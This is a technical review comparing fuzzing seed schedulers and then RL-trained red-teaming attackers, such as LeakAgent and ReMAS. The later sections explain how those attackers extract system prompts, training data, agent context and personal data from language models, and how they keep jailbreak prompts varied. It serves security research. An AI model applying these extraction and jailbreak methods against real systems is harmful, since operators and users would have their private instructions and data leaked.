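FairFuzz had an advantage on xmllint because the parser checks keywords one character at a time, with further checks nested inside, so each correct character counts as new coverage. FairFuzz can keep the correct characters while it searches for the next one. In 11 of its 20 runs it produced an input containing "<!AT", the start of a keyword, while no other fuzzer did so in more than three. FairFuzz would have had little advantage if the parser had compared the whole keyword at once, because a nearly correct keyword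 would then have given the same coverage as a wrong one.

On c++filt, favouring rare edges seems to have led the search away from the bugs. FairFuzz crashed the program in 25% of its runs, compared with 85% for AFL and 100% for FidgetyAFL and AFLFast. Many of the crashing inputs were longer than 20 kB, and one was 130 kB. FairFuzz rarely builds such long files, probably because it trims its seeds hard and ignores how many times an edge runs, so it does not favour inputs that repeat a loop. An unusually large amount of ordinary input can trigger a bug without exercising any rare edge.

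Even FairFuzz's successes are hard to credit to rarity alone. Lemieux and Sen tried to find out which of its changes helped most, but their first experiments were inconclusive. The branch mask would work just as well with a target edge chosen for another reason, such as a recent code change.

### EcoFuzz and Entropic: estimating what a seed will yield

How often inputs follow a path is only an indirect sign of whether mutating its seed can reach new paths. EcoFuzz and Entropic rely more on the results of those mutations.

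EcoFuzz treats seed scheduling as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each play earns something and reveals a little about that machine. In EcoFuzz, the machines are seeds and the reward is a new path. The fuzzer estimates each seed's chance of finding a new path and sets the seed's energy accordingly, to avoid wasting inputs on seeds that have little left to find.

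Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MobFuzz*, point out two ways in which fuzzing differs from the classic bandit problem, which has a fixed set of machines with unchanging rewards. A fuzzer keeps adding seeds, and each seed's chance of finding new paths changes during the search. For example, a seed that has found ten new paths may have none left nearby. EcoFuzz handles changing rewards by using an adversarial bandit, a version of the problem that doesn't assume rewards stay the same. It still has to try some inputs from every new seed before it has any evidence about that seed.

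MobFuzz, Zhang and colleagues' bandit fuzzer, pursues several goals at once, such as speed and memory use. It gives each untried seed the same small amount of energy. Once it has tried them all, it gives more to those that scored best. AFLFast gives each seed a short first trial for the same purpose, but doesn't record what each seed discovered.

Entropic, a scheduler for the fuzzer libFuzzer, sets energy by how much information a seed's mutants yield about the program. Its measure is based on Shannon entropy. If p_k is the share of a seed's mutants that show behaviour k, the entropy in bits is

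H = −Σ p_k · log₂ p_k

If every mutant does the same thing, H is 0, and the next mutant will probably reveal nothing new. If 99% do one thing and 1% another, H is about 0.08. If the mutants divide equally among four behaviours, H is 2. A seed whose mutants do many different things therefore gets more energy than a seed on an equally rare path whose mutants almost all end in the same rejection message. AFLFast's formula would give both seeds the same energy if their AFL scores and numbers of previous selections were also equal.

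Entropic did well in an independent comparison. *Effective Seed Scheduling for Fuzzing with Graph Centrality Analysis* (2022) tested it on 12 programs from FuzzBench, Google's standard benchmark for fuzzers, with ten runs per program. After one hour, Entropic was second only to the paper's own K-Scheduler, which led it by a median of 20% in libFuzzer's measure of coverage. K-Scheduler uses the program's control-flow graph, a map of how execution can move between blocks of code. The graph includes code that no input has reached yet, which path counts and entropy cannot show.

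### Cycle explosion

A fuzzer can reduce energy on common paths too much. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *A Feature-Oriented Corpus for Understanding, Evaluating and Improving Fuzz Testing*, generated test programs with planted bugs and controlled the obstacles to fuzzing, such as the number of paths or the number of exact values an input had to match. Since they knew the route to each bug, they could investigate why a fuzzer had missed it.

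AFLFast searched paths faster than AFL but missed some bugs that AFL found, in programs where the bug was deep or there were few paths through the code. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a state they call cycle explosion, in which AFLFast stops producing new inputs. In a program with few paths, each path's count, f(i), soon grows large, and AFLFast's formula lowers the energy as f(i) grows. The fuzzer can then cycle through its queue repeatedly while doing almost no work on any seed.

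Their remedy, AFLFast+, sets a minimum number of inputs per seed. It found paths as quickly as AFLFast and at least as many bugs as AFL on the same test programs. The experiment shows that a common path can still lead to a bug, in which case the fuzzer has to keep mutating that path's seed. But the programs were synthetic and built to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often cycle explosion happens in ordinary software.

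### Random selection as a baseline

The least favourable result for AFLFast comes from *PrescientFuzz* (Blackwell and Clark, 2024), a study of a different scheduler. Blackwell and Clark replaced the AFLFast-based scheduler in a fuzzer built from LibAFL, a library of fuzzing components, with their own. As a control, they also ran a version that chose seeds at random. FuzzBench ran each version up to 20 times on 23 programs, for up to 23 hours per run.

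In the long run, random selection had higher median coverage than the AFLFast-based scheduler on 13 programs, lower on seven and equal on three. The difference was less than 1% on 17 of the 23 programs. The largest relative gap was on the encryption library mbedtls, where random selection reached 3,416.5 edges and the AFLFast-based scheduler 3,105, a lead of 10%. The AFLFast-based scheduler's largest lead was between 3 and 4%, on libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic. Averaged over all 23 programs, random selection was ahead by about 0.8%, and more than half of that came from mbedtls.

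This is good evidence that the AFLFast-based scheduler brought no general benefit in a modern fuzzer. It is weaker evidence against rarity weighting, because LibAFL's scheduler also selects only AFL-style favourites. Blackwell and Clark suspect that this restriction hurt performance by making the seeds less varied. A fairer test of rarity weighting would let both schedulers choose from the whole queue.

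Blackwell and Clark's own scheduler, PrescientFuzz, applies rarity to unexplored code, whereas AFLFast compares paths it has already taken. PrescientFuzz uses the program's control-flow graph to find the unexplored blocks beyond each seed's path, then weights the seeds to even out the effort between those blocks. Suppose three seeds lead towards block J and only one towards block N. Equal weights would give J three quarters of the effort, so PrescientFuzz gives each of the first three seeds a weight of 1/3 and the fourth a weight of 1. It also favours nearby blocks and fast seeds. On FuzzBench's relative scale, where 100 means the best coverage on every program, PrescientFuzz scored 99.05 after 23 hours and the AFLFast-based version scored 97.79.

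More recent work also suggests that variety among the seeds matters. In *RandSet*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AFL++ ignores its favourites in more than 98% of selections on FuzzBench programs and makes a weighted random choice from the whole queue. They argue that the queue grows so large that promising seeds get lost, while a fixed set of favourites offers too little choice. Their fuzzer, RandSet, picks a new random subset each time, which covers all the program features of the full queue with only about 4 to 6% of the seeds.

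RandSet increased AFL++'s coverage by 3.57% on FuzzBench and by 16.58% on a separate set of programs. On Magma, a benchmark with known bugs, it triggered up to seven more bugs than the leading existing fuzzer. RandSet doesn't use path frequencies, but its selection rule still favours some rare seeds. If only one seed covers a feature, that seed is in every subset, while seeds that duplicate one another alternate between subsets. Under this rule, a feature is rare when few stored seeds have it, even if millions of discarded inputs have exercised it.

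Random selection is also hard to beat because it takes almost no computation. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023), which introduces another bandit scheduler, notes that a scheduler has to balance precision against overhead. In PrescientFuzz, constantly updating the weights took too long on programs with over 20,000 blocks and 1,000 seeds, so it now waits ten times as long as each update took before starting the next.

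### Programs, time budgets and starting seeds

Whether favouring rare paths helps seems to depend most on the program being tested. Klees and colleagues found that AFLFast generally beat AFL on the binutils programs, as Böhme and colleagues had also reported, but had no statistically significant advantage on the image programs. FairFuzz did best on programs with many nested checks. On some programs, no scheduler can improve much. In Blackwell and Clark's experiment, coverage of the JSON library jsoncpp had almost stopped growing within 15 minutes, and all three schedulers finished with a median of 517 edges.

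How the benefit changes over time is harder to generalise about, but better seed selection tends to help most at the start, because a fuzzer that runs long enough tries nearly every seed anyway. *Effective Seed Scheduling for Fuzzing with Graph Centrality Analysis* gives this explanation for why K-Scheduler's lead over AFL-based schedulers was larger after one hour than after 24. PrescientFuzz's lead over the AFLFast-based version also shrank slightly, from 1.6 points after two hours to 1.3 at the end.

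How AFLFast compares with AFL can depend on how long they run. On gif2png, starting from an empty file, AFLFast had found nearly 40 crashes after 13 hours and AFL none, but after 24 hours AFLFast had found 52 and AFL 39. On nm, starting from valid files, AFL was significantly ahead after six hours, but AFLFast had overtaken it by 24. The nm result fits Böhme and colleagues' comparison of schedules, in which explore led early and then fell behind FAST. AFL had adopted explore by the time of the nm test. A tester with an hour might therefore reasonably choose a different schedule from a tester with a day.

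The starting seed can matter more than the scheduler. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes in nm when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a small valid file, where AFL found 23. Raw crash counts are a flawed measure, but these suggest that much of AFLFast's advantage on nm depended on starting from an empty file. A fuzzer that starts that way first has to discover inputs that pass the program's initial checks, so a schedule that spends less time on rejected inputs helps more.

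Schedulers also make less difference than the other parts of a fuzzer. On the same FuzzBench scale, the original AFL scored 84.07 after 23 hours, AFL++ 95.45, and the LibAFL fuzzer with the AFLFast-based scheduler 97.79. AFL++ and LibAFL improve on AFL in many ways, including a technique that records the values the program compares with its input and inserts them into new inputs. Blackwell and Clark think that the power of the mutations largely determines where coverage levels off, and that scheduling mainly determines how soon it gets there.

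AFL++'s developers still recommend rarity weighting, but only as one option. The *Frequently asked questions (FAQ)* lists explore (the default) and fast (which is rarity-weighted) as the two most effective schedules. It advises testers who run several fuzzers in parallel to give them different schedules, with most of them on one of those two. AFL++ also has a "rare" schedule, which concentrates on seeds that exercise rare edges, but its developers still label it experimental. They changed how AFL++ selects seeds in version 4.21c, after analysing two core-years of queue data. According to the *Changelog*, the new method noticeably improved coverage, "although the results seem counterintuitive".

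## How does an RL attacker explore when it looks for private text?

People wrote most early prompts for testing privacy leaks by hand, and the few automated methods could extract only system prompts. LeakAgent, an 8-billion-parameter attacker that Nie and colleagues trained with PPO, targets both system prompts and training data. It has only black-box access to the target model, so it can send prompts and read responses but can't see weights or token probabilities.

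LeakAgent has no coverage signal to show how far a failed prompt got. Only the reward guides it, so its exploration depends heavily on how much reward a near miss receives.

### Partial credit for partial leaks

An all-or-nothing reward would teach an untrained attacker almost nothing. LeakAgent therefore calculates a graded score for how closely the response matches the private text:

1. It counts word edits. The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other.
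2. It slides a window along the response and keeps the stretch that best matches the private text. A target may put an apology before the leaked text or a comment after it, and with a window those extra words don't add to the distance.
3. It passes the distance through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1.

Let d be the smallest distance found, divided by the length of the text, so that 0 means a perfect copy and 1 means that every word is wrong. The score is

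1 / (1 + exp(−k · (−ln d − x₀)))

with k = 5 and x₀ = 0.6, which comes to about 1 / (1 + 20d⁵). For a private text of ten words, it works out as follows, next to a simpler score that falls in a straight line:

| Words wrong | d | LeakAgent's score | Straight-line score, 1 − d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

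Nie and colleagues print the formula with the raw number of edits in place of d. Taken literally, the formula would give a response with one wrong word a score of about 0.05, and one with two wrong words less than 0.002, even if the private text ran to hundreds of words. Nearly perfect leaks would earn almost nothing, so Nie and colleagues must mean the distance divided by length. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason to divide by length. Raw distances grow with the length of the text, so the rewards vary widely between texts and can destabilise training.

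The sigmoid makes the reward rise fastest in the middle of the range. Going from eight wrong words to five adds 0.48, while going from ten to eight adds only 0.08. An attacker whose best response shares a few words with the private text therefore gets a weak signal for improving, and a strong one only after it has recovered a fair part of the text.

At the other end, correcting the last two words adds less than 0.01. That does little harm if a tester wants to know what a system prompt is about. It matters more if the prompt contains a password, because the missing word may be the password itself. It also matters for memorisation tests that require an exact match.

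The second part of the reward is a length term, which favours responses about as long as the private text. A very long response contains many windows, and one of them may match the private text fairly well by chance. The length term reduces the reward the attacker gets from eliciting long responses that match in this way.

### Varied openings and a bonus for new prompts

Nie and colleagues add two devices against mode collapse, one in how the attacker samples its prompts and the other in the reward.

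When sampling, the attacker explores by using a high temperature for the first few tokens of each prompt. A language model gives every possible next token a score z and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Raising T evens out the probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1 have probabilities of 75% and 25% at T = 2.

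A high temperature throughout would produce garbled prompts, because each unlikely word makes the next one harder to fit. The extra randomness is useful in the opening, because the rest of the prompt depends on it. Tava's attacker also lost much of its variety there. With LeakAgent's method, the attacker tries many openings and then continues each one fluently.

Temperature changes which prompts the attacker tries, but PPO still reinforces the ones that score best. LeakAgent also changes the score itself, by keeping an archive of prompts that have scored above 0.9 and giving a diversity bonus of 0.2 to a prompt unlike those in the archive.

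The size of the bonus makes sense because the sigmoid is nearly flat at high recovery. Once an attacker has a prompt that recovers eight words in ten, perfecting the leak would add less than 0.01 to its reward, while finding a different prompt that works as well would add 0.2. Switching to a much weaker prompt would still lower the reward, since a new prompt that recovers two words in ten would score about 0.33 even with the bonus, a third of the old prompt's score.

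The archive's threshold is also looser than it sounds. Ignoring the length term, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.35, so a prompt can enter the archive when a third of the recovered words are wrong. Until a prompt passes the threshold, the archive is empty and the bonus is the same for every prompt, so the attacker's exploration depends on temperature and the randomness of an untrained policy.

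The exploration bonus rewards prompts that differ from other prompts. Two differently worded prompts that recover the same passage can both earn it, while a slight rewording that recovers a new passage may not. This makes no difference when the target is a single system prompt, but a tester trying to extract training data would want the bonus to compare the recovered passages instead.

### Choosing a passage before recovering it

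LeakAgent's reward is computed by comparing each response with a known private text. For system prompts, testers can easily supply that text by writing their own prompts, training the attacker on them and then trying it on others. Training data is harder because a model has memorised only a small share of it. If the tester rewarded the attacker for recovering a randomly chosen passage, the attacker would usually be searching for text that the target can't produce.

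Nie and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the attacker looks for any passage that the target leaks. In the second, that passage becomes the private text in the reward, and the attacker trains to recover it. This is somewhat like how a greybox fuzzer keeps a partial success and works from it, but the second stage also deliberately narrows the search from anything the target might leak to a passage it has already leaked.

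The tester needs a copy of the training data for this, even though the attacker has no access to the target's internals. Nie and colleagues used OLMo, an open model with published training data. The developer of a closed model could do the same with its own data. Outsiders would have to train the attacker against an open model and hope its prompts also worked on the closed one.

### LeakAgent and PromptFuzz on system prompts

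For system prompt extraction, Nie and colleagues trained the attacker on 88 system prompts and tested it on 58 others, with six language models as targets. Without separate sets, an attacker could score well by learning to elicit particular phrases from prompts it had seen in training.

LeakAgent did better overall than the methods it was compared with, including PromptFuzz, which mutates a stock of existing prompts much as a fuzzer mutates files. On Llama-3.1-70B, however, PromptFuzz scored higher.

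That exception matters more than one result in six normally would, because PromptFuzz wasn't designed specifically for this task. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* classes it as a tool for testing prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model to follow, rather than as an attack specifically for reconstructing system prompts. LeakAgent, by contrast, had a reward designed for the task. A fuzzer with mutations and an oracle designed for leaks might have closed some of the gap on the other models.

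Comparing LeakAgent with PromptFuzz can't show whether fuzzer-style scheduling suits prompts, because the two methods differ in much more than scheduling. LeakAgent writes new prompts and updates its policy after each batch, while PromptFuzz mutates existing prompts. If LeakAgent performs better, the reason may be that a trained model writes better prompts than mutation produces, regardless of how the fuzzer chooses which prompt to mutate next.

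### Training data from OLMo

Nie and colleagues then sent 20,000 queries to OLMo. By their count, 5.9% of LeakAgent's queries, or about 1,180, extracted training data. The other methods succeeded with 0.04% to 0.2% of queries, or 8 to 40. LeakAgent's rate was about 30 times that of the next-best method.

This is a hit rate, so it doesn't show how many different passages the attacker recovered. The effect is still large, and it appeared on the task that earlier automated methods had not attempted. The other methods succeeded only 8 to 40 times in 20,000 queries, so a tester using them would barely have noticed that the model leaked.

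An attacker can reach high extraction rates without training, though. *Retracing the Past* (2025) describes an automated method that doesn't use RL or any knowledge of the training data, and reports verbatim extraction rates of up to 22.2% on Llama 2 70B and 16.0% on Llama 1 65B. The method builds on the observation that models tend to emit memorised text when they become very uncertain about the next token. Its targets are different from LeakAgent's and much larger, so the rates don't show that it is better, but they do suggest that a good hypothesis about when models leak can help an attacker as much as extensive training.

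RL also helps with the related task of detecting whether a given text was in a model's training data. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses RL to get a model to reconstruct the text and compares the result with plain repeated sampling. On paraphrased passages from Olmo 3's training mix, the versions with RL did better on average in word overlap, similarity of meaning and length of the longest matching sequence.

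On a harder set of Wikipedia passages, RL again improved word overlap and similarity of meaning, but repeated sampling found longer matching sequences and covered more of the text. The paper attributes this to RL improving the measures that resemble its reward. The same could be true of LeakAgent, whose reward for system prompts is close to the similarity score that Nie and colleagues use to judge the results.

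### How much do the exploration devices add?

Nie and colleagues also trained LeakAgent with parts removed. Without the diversity bonus, the recovered text was about 10% less similar to the private text. Removing the high temperature at the start of each prompt made training take longer but changed the final result little. This fits how the two techniques work, since temperature matters most while the archive is empty.

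The bonus for new prompts also led the attacker to better ones, as measured by similarity rather than variety, presumably because it would otherwise have settled on the first prompt that worked reasonably well. The same thing happens in fuzzing when a schedule moves on from a seed early and finds a more productive one.

But 10% is a modest gain, and Nie and colleagues admit that the training is unstable. Repeating it with only the random numbers changed can produce noticeably different attackers. The fuzzing runs by Klees and colleagues showed that chance can hide a much larger difference when each method runs only once. A tester who wanted to rely on the bonus would have to train several attackers with it and several without it, then compare the spread of results as well as the averages. Each run trains a model with 8 billion parameters, so repetition takes far more computation than it does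 in fuzzing.

### A pool of past successes

Jia and colleagues trained an attacker, ReMAS, to extract system prompts from multi-agent systems. In these systems, a coordinator model passes the user's query, sometimes reworded, to one of several specialised models called sub-agents, each with its own hidden system prompt. The attacker has to get its query to the right sub-agent without the coordinator rewording it too much, and then get the sub-agent to reveal its prompt. ReMAS trains a separate policy for each job. Both policies start from a 7-billion-parameter model and build on existing prompts. The extraction policy rewrites prompts from a set of 600 taken from company traffic.

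Like LeakAgent, ReMAS gives partial credit for partial leaks, but it averages two simpler scores. One is a similarity score that falls linearly with the edit distance, divided by the length of the response or the system prompt, whichever is longer. The other is exp(−3 · L), where L is the difference between their lengths divided by the system prompt's length. ReMAS doesn't use a sliding window, which can lead to odd results.

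If a response reproduces a 100-word system prompt perfectly and then adds 100 words of comment, the similarity is 0.5, the length score is 0.05, and the reward is about 0.27. A 100-word response that has nothing to do with the system prompt gets 0 for similarity and 1 for length, so its reward is 0.5, about twice that of the complete leak. Most refusals are short, and a 20-word refusal would get only about 0.05, which may be why training worked anyway. With LeakAgent's window, the complete leak would have an edit distance of zero.

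ReMAS explores differently from LeakAgent. Whenever a rewritten prompt earns a higher reward than the original, ReMAS stores it in a "strategy pool" with a one-sentence summary that another language model writes. The pool keeps the 1,000 entries with the largest improvements. When the attacker gets a new prompt to rewrite, ReMAS looks up entries that began from similar prompts to use as examples. If any of them improved the reward by at least 0.5, the attacker gets the best one. Otherwise it gets up to three with smaller gains, or, if there are none, weak ones marked as examples to avoid.

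ReMAS uses its pool to steer the attacker towards what has worked, the opposite of how LeakAgent uses its archive. The same few entries could then come up at every step, and the attacker would learn to imitate them. To prevent this, ReMAS also draws 200 entries at random from the pool and, with 30% probability, includes one of them among the examples.

Jia and colleagues trained the extraction policy without the pool, with the pool, and with both the pool and the random draws. The pool raised success by far the most, but it tended to make the prompts less varied. Adding the random draws recovered a little of the variety and usually raised success further.

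Variety alone therefore helped little here, since the version without a pool generally wrote more varied prompts and did much worse. Variety among approaches that had already worked seems to be what helped. RandSet works similarly in fuzzing, choosing at random among seeds that have each qualified for the queue. Neither method counts how often it has tried each option. An entry in ReMAS's pool records how much it improved the reward, but has no equivalent of AFLFast's s(i) or f(i).

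ReMAS extracted the system prompt in 81% of test queries, averaged over seven kinds of sub-agent, according to a judge model that could see the true prompt. AutoDAN-Turbo, which also keeps a library of strategies but doesn't train its attacker's weights, extracted it in 21%. PAIR and TAP, which refine each prompt step by step, extracted it in 6% and 4%.

Part of ReMAS's lead came from reaching the right sub-agent, which it did 99% of the time, compared with 62% for AutoDAN-Turbo. Among the queries that reached it, the success rates come to about 81% for ReMAS and 34% for AutoDAN-Turbo, so ReMAS was also much better at the extraction itself. During training, ReMAS had the advantage of seeing which sub-agent the coordinator chose and what text it passed on.

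Each kind of sub-agent had 100 test queries but only two system prompts that the attacker hadn't trained on, for a total of 14 private texts, all written by GPT-4o. When Jia and colleagues moved the attack to four other models of similar size, the success rate fell to between 48% and 64%. They didn't test LeakAgent, so there is no direct comparison between a novelty bonus and a pool of successes.

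### Other kinds of private text

Later attackers also look for text that belongs to users. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an attacker to get an agent to disclose its working context, which may include the user's request, the conversation so far and the list of installed tools. An attacker can't see a real user's context, so they train it on simulated users. To save queries, they test each candidate attack on one simulated user chosen at random. This makes the reward noisier, because a good candidate can score badly with an unlucky draw. The attacker again learns from a library of strategies that worked before. ContextLeak and ReMAS share a first author, so they don't provide independent evidence for using such a library.

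*Adaptive Backtracking for Privacy Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) is mainly about a defence, but its experiments include an attacker trained with GRPO. The private text is personal data in documents that the target retrieves to answer a question. The researchers trained the attacker against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model whose system prompt strictly forbade disclosing such data. The attacker had the highest success rate of the methods they compared, and it still did well against the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. The reward kept fluctuating late in training, which the paper describes as normal for GRPO.

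Each of these attackers has a reward designed for one kind of leak. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) uses a less precise reward to cover many goals, including getting a target to send personal data to an outside address. The reward is 0 if the attacker's output contains no usable attack, 0.2 if the attack fails and 1 if it succeeds. A detector program checks whether the attack succeeded.

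The attacker learns from the 0.2 to write its attacks in the right format. Unlike LeakAgent's reward, the 0.2 doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. But the tester can add a new goal by supplying a detector, without needing a private text to compare with. Even with this coarser reward, RL usually raised the success rate above that of the untrained model, Qwen3-8B.

An attacker can also learn from earlier attempts without RL. In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation* (2025), a language model reviews previous trials and proposes better instructions for the attacking agent, which then tries to get information out of another agent over several turns. The search changes the attacker's instructions but not the model's weights. A tester can read those instructions, compare them and go back to an earlier version, much as a fuzzer can return to an old seed. An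 attacker trained by RL can return to an earlier state only if the tester saved a copy of its weights.

### Targets that leak too rarely to learn from

LeakAgent's targets are now old. Meta released one of them, Llama-3.1-70B, in July 2024, and the success rates may not hold for current models. Stronger targets are a particular problem for an RL attacker because it needs some successes before it can learn to produce more.

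*Climbing the Hill* (2026) analyses this problem for prompt injection. An algorithm like GRPO can learn only from a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure. If each prompt succeeds with probability s and a group has K prompts, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

Tava's attacker started with a 4% success rate. At that rate, nearly half of all groups of 16 would be mixed. At 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups would be, and at 0.001%, about one in 6,000. The paper reports that untrained attackers almost never succeed against the most robust targets, so existing RL methods can't start learning. Its remedy is a curriculum, in which the attacker trains on easier cases before harder ones.

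Partial credit relieves this problem when the target leaks a little. Two responses that reveal different amounts of the private text get different scores, and the attacker can learn from the difference even if neither counts as a success. Partial credit helps much less when the target refuses every time. The refusals will still get slightly different scores, because some happen to share a few more common words with the private text. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it would turn these accidental differences into full-sized advantages, and the attacker would learn from noise.

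### Longer prompts and hidden output

System prompts have changed as well as models. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested an existing extraction method on 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest were persona descriptions of about 100 tokens. The most complex came from commercial services, and some had more than 4,000 tokens, with rules for tools, formatting and safety. With each increase in complexity, the extracted prompts matched the real ones less closely on all five measures. The match also got worse when the service showed users only the final answer and hid the model's reasoning and tool use.

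The method in that test didn't use RL, so LeakAgent might do better. But LeakAgent's reward depends on the target printing the private text nearly word for word, and a system that shows only an agent's actions may never print it.

Li and colleagues propose an attack that rebuilds a long prompt section by section. It tracks how much new information each step brings, and stops or restarts when steps add little or nothing new. EcoFuzz similarly gives less energy to a seed that is unlikely to lead to new discoveries. On average, the attack matched the true prompts about 12% better than earlier methods. That improvement is for the whole method, and it is unclear how much of it comes from the stopping rule.

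Scores based on word overlap can also mislead. In one example, the real instruction is for an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. One attempted reconstruction copies the wording but says the agent must refuse to do each of these things. Another has the right content in a different format. On ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap with a maximum of 100, the reconstruction with the opposite meaning scores 84 and the correct one scores 27.

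Edit distance has the same weakness. Seven word edits turn the false version into the true one, so their linear similarity is about 0.74. An attacker trained on such a score gets a high reward for text that would badly mislead a tester about the system. Li and colleagues prefer measures that compare whole sentences and check for important keywords.

Outside an experiment, an attacker often has no true prompt to compare an extraction with. *Just Ask* (2026) studies that situation, with an attacker who knows only that the target is a language model behind a chat interface. It judges an extraction by whether repeating the same technique gives a stable result and whether different techniques give texts with similar meanings.

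Getting the same text each time one prompt is repeated is weak evidence that the text is the real system prompt, because a model may invent the same plausible one each time. Invention is less likely if several quite different prompts produce the same text. An attacker that has collapsed to a single effective prompt may therefore obtain a system prompt but be unable to confirm it, which gives testers a reason to keep the attacker's prompts varied even when there is only one text to find.

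## How do other RL red-teaming methods keep their attacks varied?

LeakAgent's bonus for unfamiliar prompts is one of several remedies for mode collapse. Researchers developed most of the others for attackers that try to elicit harmful content, and tested them only on that task, usually with a classifier's score as the reward. The exception is ReMAS, which Jia and colleagues tested on system prompts. The harmful-content results show how varied a method can keep its prompts while the attacks still work, but they are not direct evidence that it would recover more private text.

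### Distance from past attempts

An attacker can earn extra reward for prompts unlike those it has already written. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, introduced this idea to red-teaming from earlier RL research on exploration. They suggest that collapse has a second cause besides the pursuit of reward, which is that even a policy that keeps some randomness has no incentive to try anything new. Their objective has a remedy for each. The attacker maximises the average of

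R(y) − β · KL − λ · log π(x) + Σ λᵢ · Bᵢ(x)

where R(y) is the harmfulness of response y, KL is the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model, and π(x) is the probability that the policy gives to prompt x. The term with log π(x) is an entropy bonus, which pays more for prompts that the attacker rarely writes. The B terms are novelty rewards. One falls as the prompt shares more short word sequences with earlier prompts. The other compares text embeddings, and equals minus the sum of the new prompt's similarities to every earlier one.

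The comparison covers every prompt from training, whether or not it worked. Because the second novelty reward adds up similarities, it roughly counts how often the attacker has written something similar. A prompt that closely resembles a thousand earlier ones loses about ten times as much as one that resembles a hundred. The attacker therefore can't keep earning the reward by alternating between a few prompts.

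Hong and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model. The attacker added a few words to the start of a film review to make GPT-2 continue it offensively. It drew about as many offensive responses as an attacker trained with ordinary RL, but its prompts were much more varied. Against models trained to follow instructions, it drew more offensive responses than the ordinary RL attacker and its prompts were again more varied.

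A later comparison at OpenAI was less favourable. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tested the curiosity rewards alongside their own method, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Their attacker receives a specific goal each time, such as getting the target to explain a particular crime. It then makes several attempts in a row and can see its earlier ones. From the second attempt on, it earns a diversity reward of

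1 − max sim( style(new attempt), style(earlier attempt) )

where the maximum runs over the earlier attempts in the same sequence. Only the most similar one counts, so a single near copy costs as much as several.

Attempts at the same goal share a subject, which would make them look alike even if their tactics differed. Beutel and colleagues therefore remove the subject before comparing attempts. They find the directions in the embedding space that the current batch of goals occupies, subtract the part of each attempt's embedding that lies along those directions, and compare what is left, which they call the style. Two prompts that fit different crimes into the same template then count as similar.

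Beutel and colleagues multiply the reward for success by the diversity reward, whereas Hong and colleagues add the two. When the rewards are added, an attacker can make up for a failed attempt by making it very unusual. Multiplying them prevents this, because a success score near zero brings the whole reward close to zero. The attacker still learned to inflate its diversity reward by padding its prompts with arbitrary text that made them look different, so Beutel and colleagues added a length penalty.

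These are their results for harmful content, averaged over three training runs and ten attempts per goal. Higher diversity scores mean more varied prompts.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL, one example attack | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary RL | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| RL with goals, no diversity reward | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
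| RL with goals, reward for overall diversity | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| RL with goals, reward for style diversity | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

An attacker trained with ordinary RL nearly always succeeded but wrote almost the same prompt each time. Giving the attacker varied goals, and rewarding it for staying close to an example attack for each goal, raised overall diversity from 0.02 to 0.11. Adding a diversity reward then raised it by at most another 0.04. That reward had a larger effect on variety in style, but fewer attacks succeeded. The curiosity attacker's success rate had a spread of 42 percentage points across runs, so its average is a poor guide to what a tester would get from one run.

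In a second task, the attacker hid instructions in web pages and tool results that the target would read. Rewarding style diversity instead of overall diversity raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 but lowered the success rate from 42% to 35%. In both tasks, the attackers trained with a diversity reward kept finding more varied attacks over ten attempts, though they had trained on sequences of only five.

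However, attacks are compared only within one sequence, so an attacker could learn five different styles and reuse them for every goal without lowering its reward. Hong and colleagues' method prevents this by keeping a longer memory of past attacks.

### Distance within a batch

GRPO already generates a group of prompts for each request, so a tester can compare them with one another and keep no history at all. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, do this by ranking. In each group of six, they order the eligible prompts by how little they resemble the rest in wording and meaning, and pay

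diversity reward = rank / (number of eligible prompts − 1)

with ranks starting from 0. If all six prompts are eligible, they earn 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In an early stage of training, a prompt is eligible if it sticks to the assigned request. In the main stage, it also has to succeed, and it then earns 1 plus the diversity reward. A failure earns nothing, however original it is.

Ranking successful prompts by how unusual they are suits GRPO, which would learn nothing from a group of six successes if they all earned the same reward. With ranking, the most unusual success has an advantage of about +1.5 and the least unusual about −1.5, so an attacker that always succeeds is trained only to vary its prompts. But ranks don't reflect how large the differences are. If the six prompts are nearly identical, the one with the oddest punctuation might still get the full bonus.

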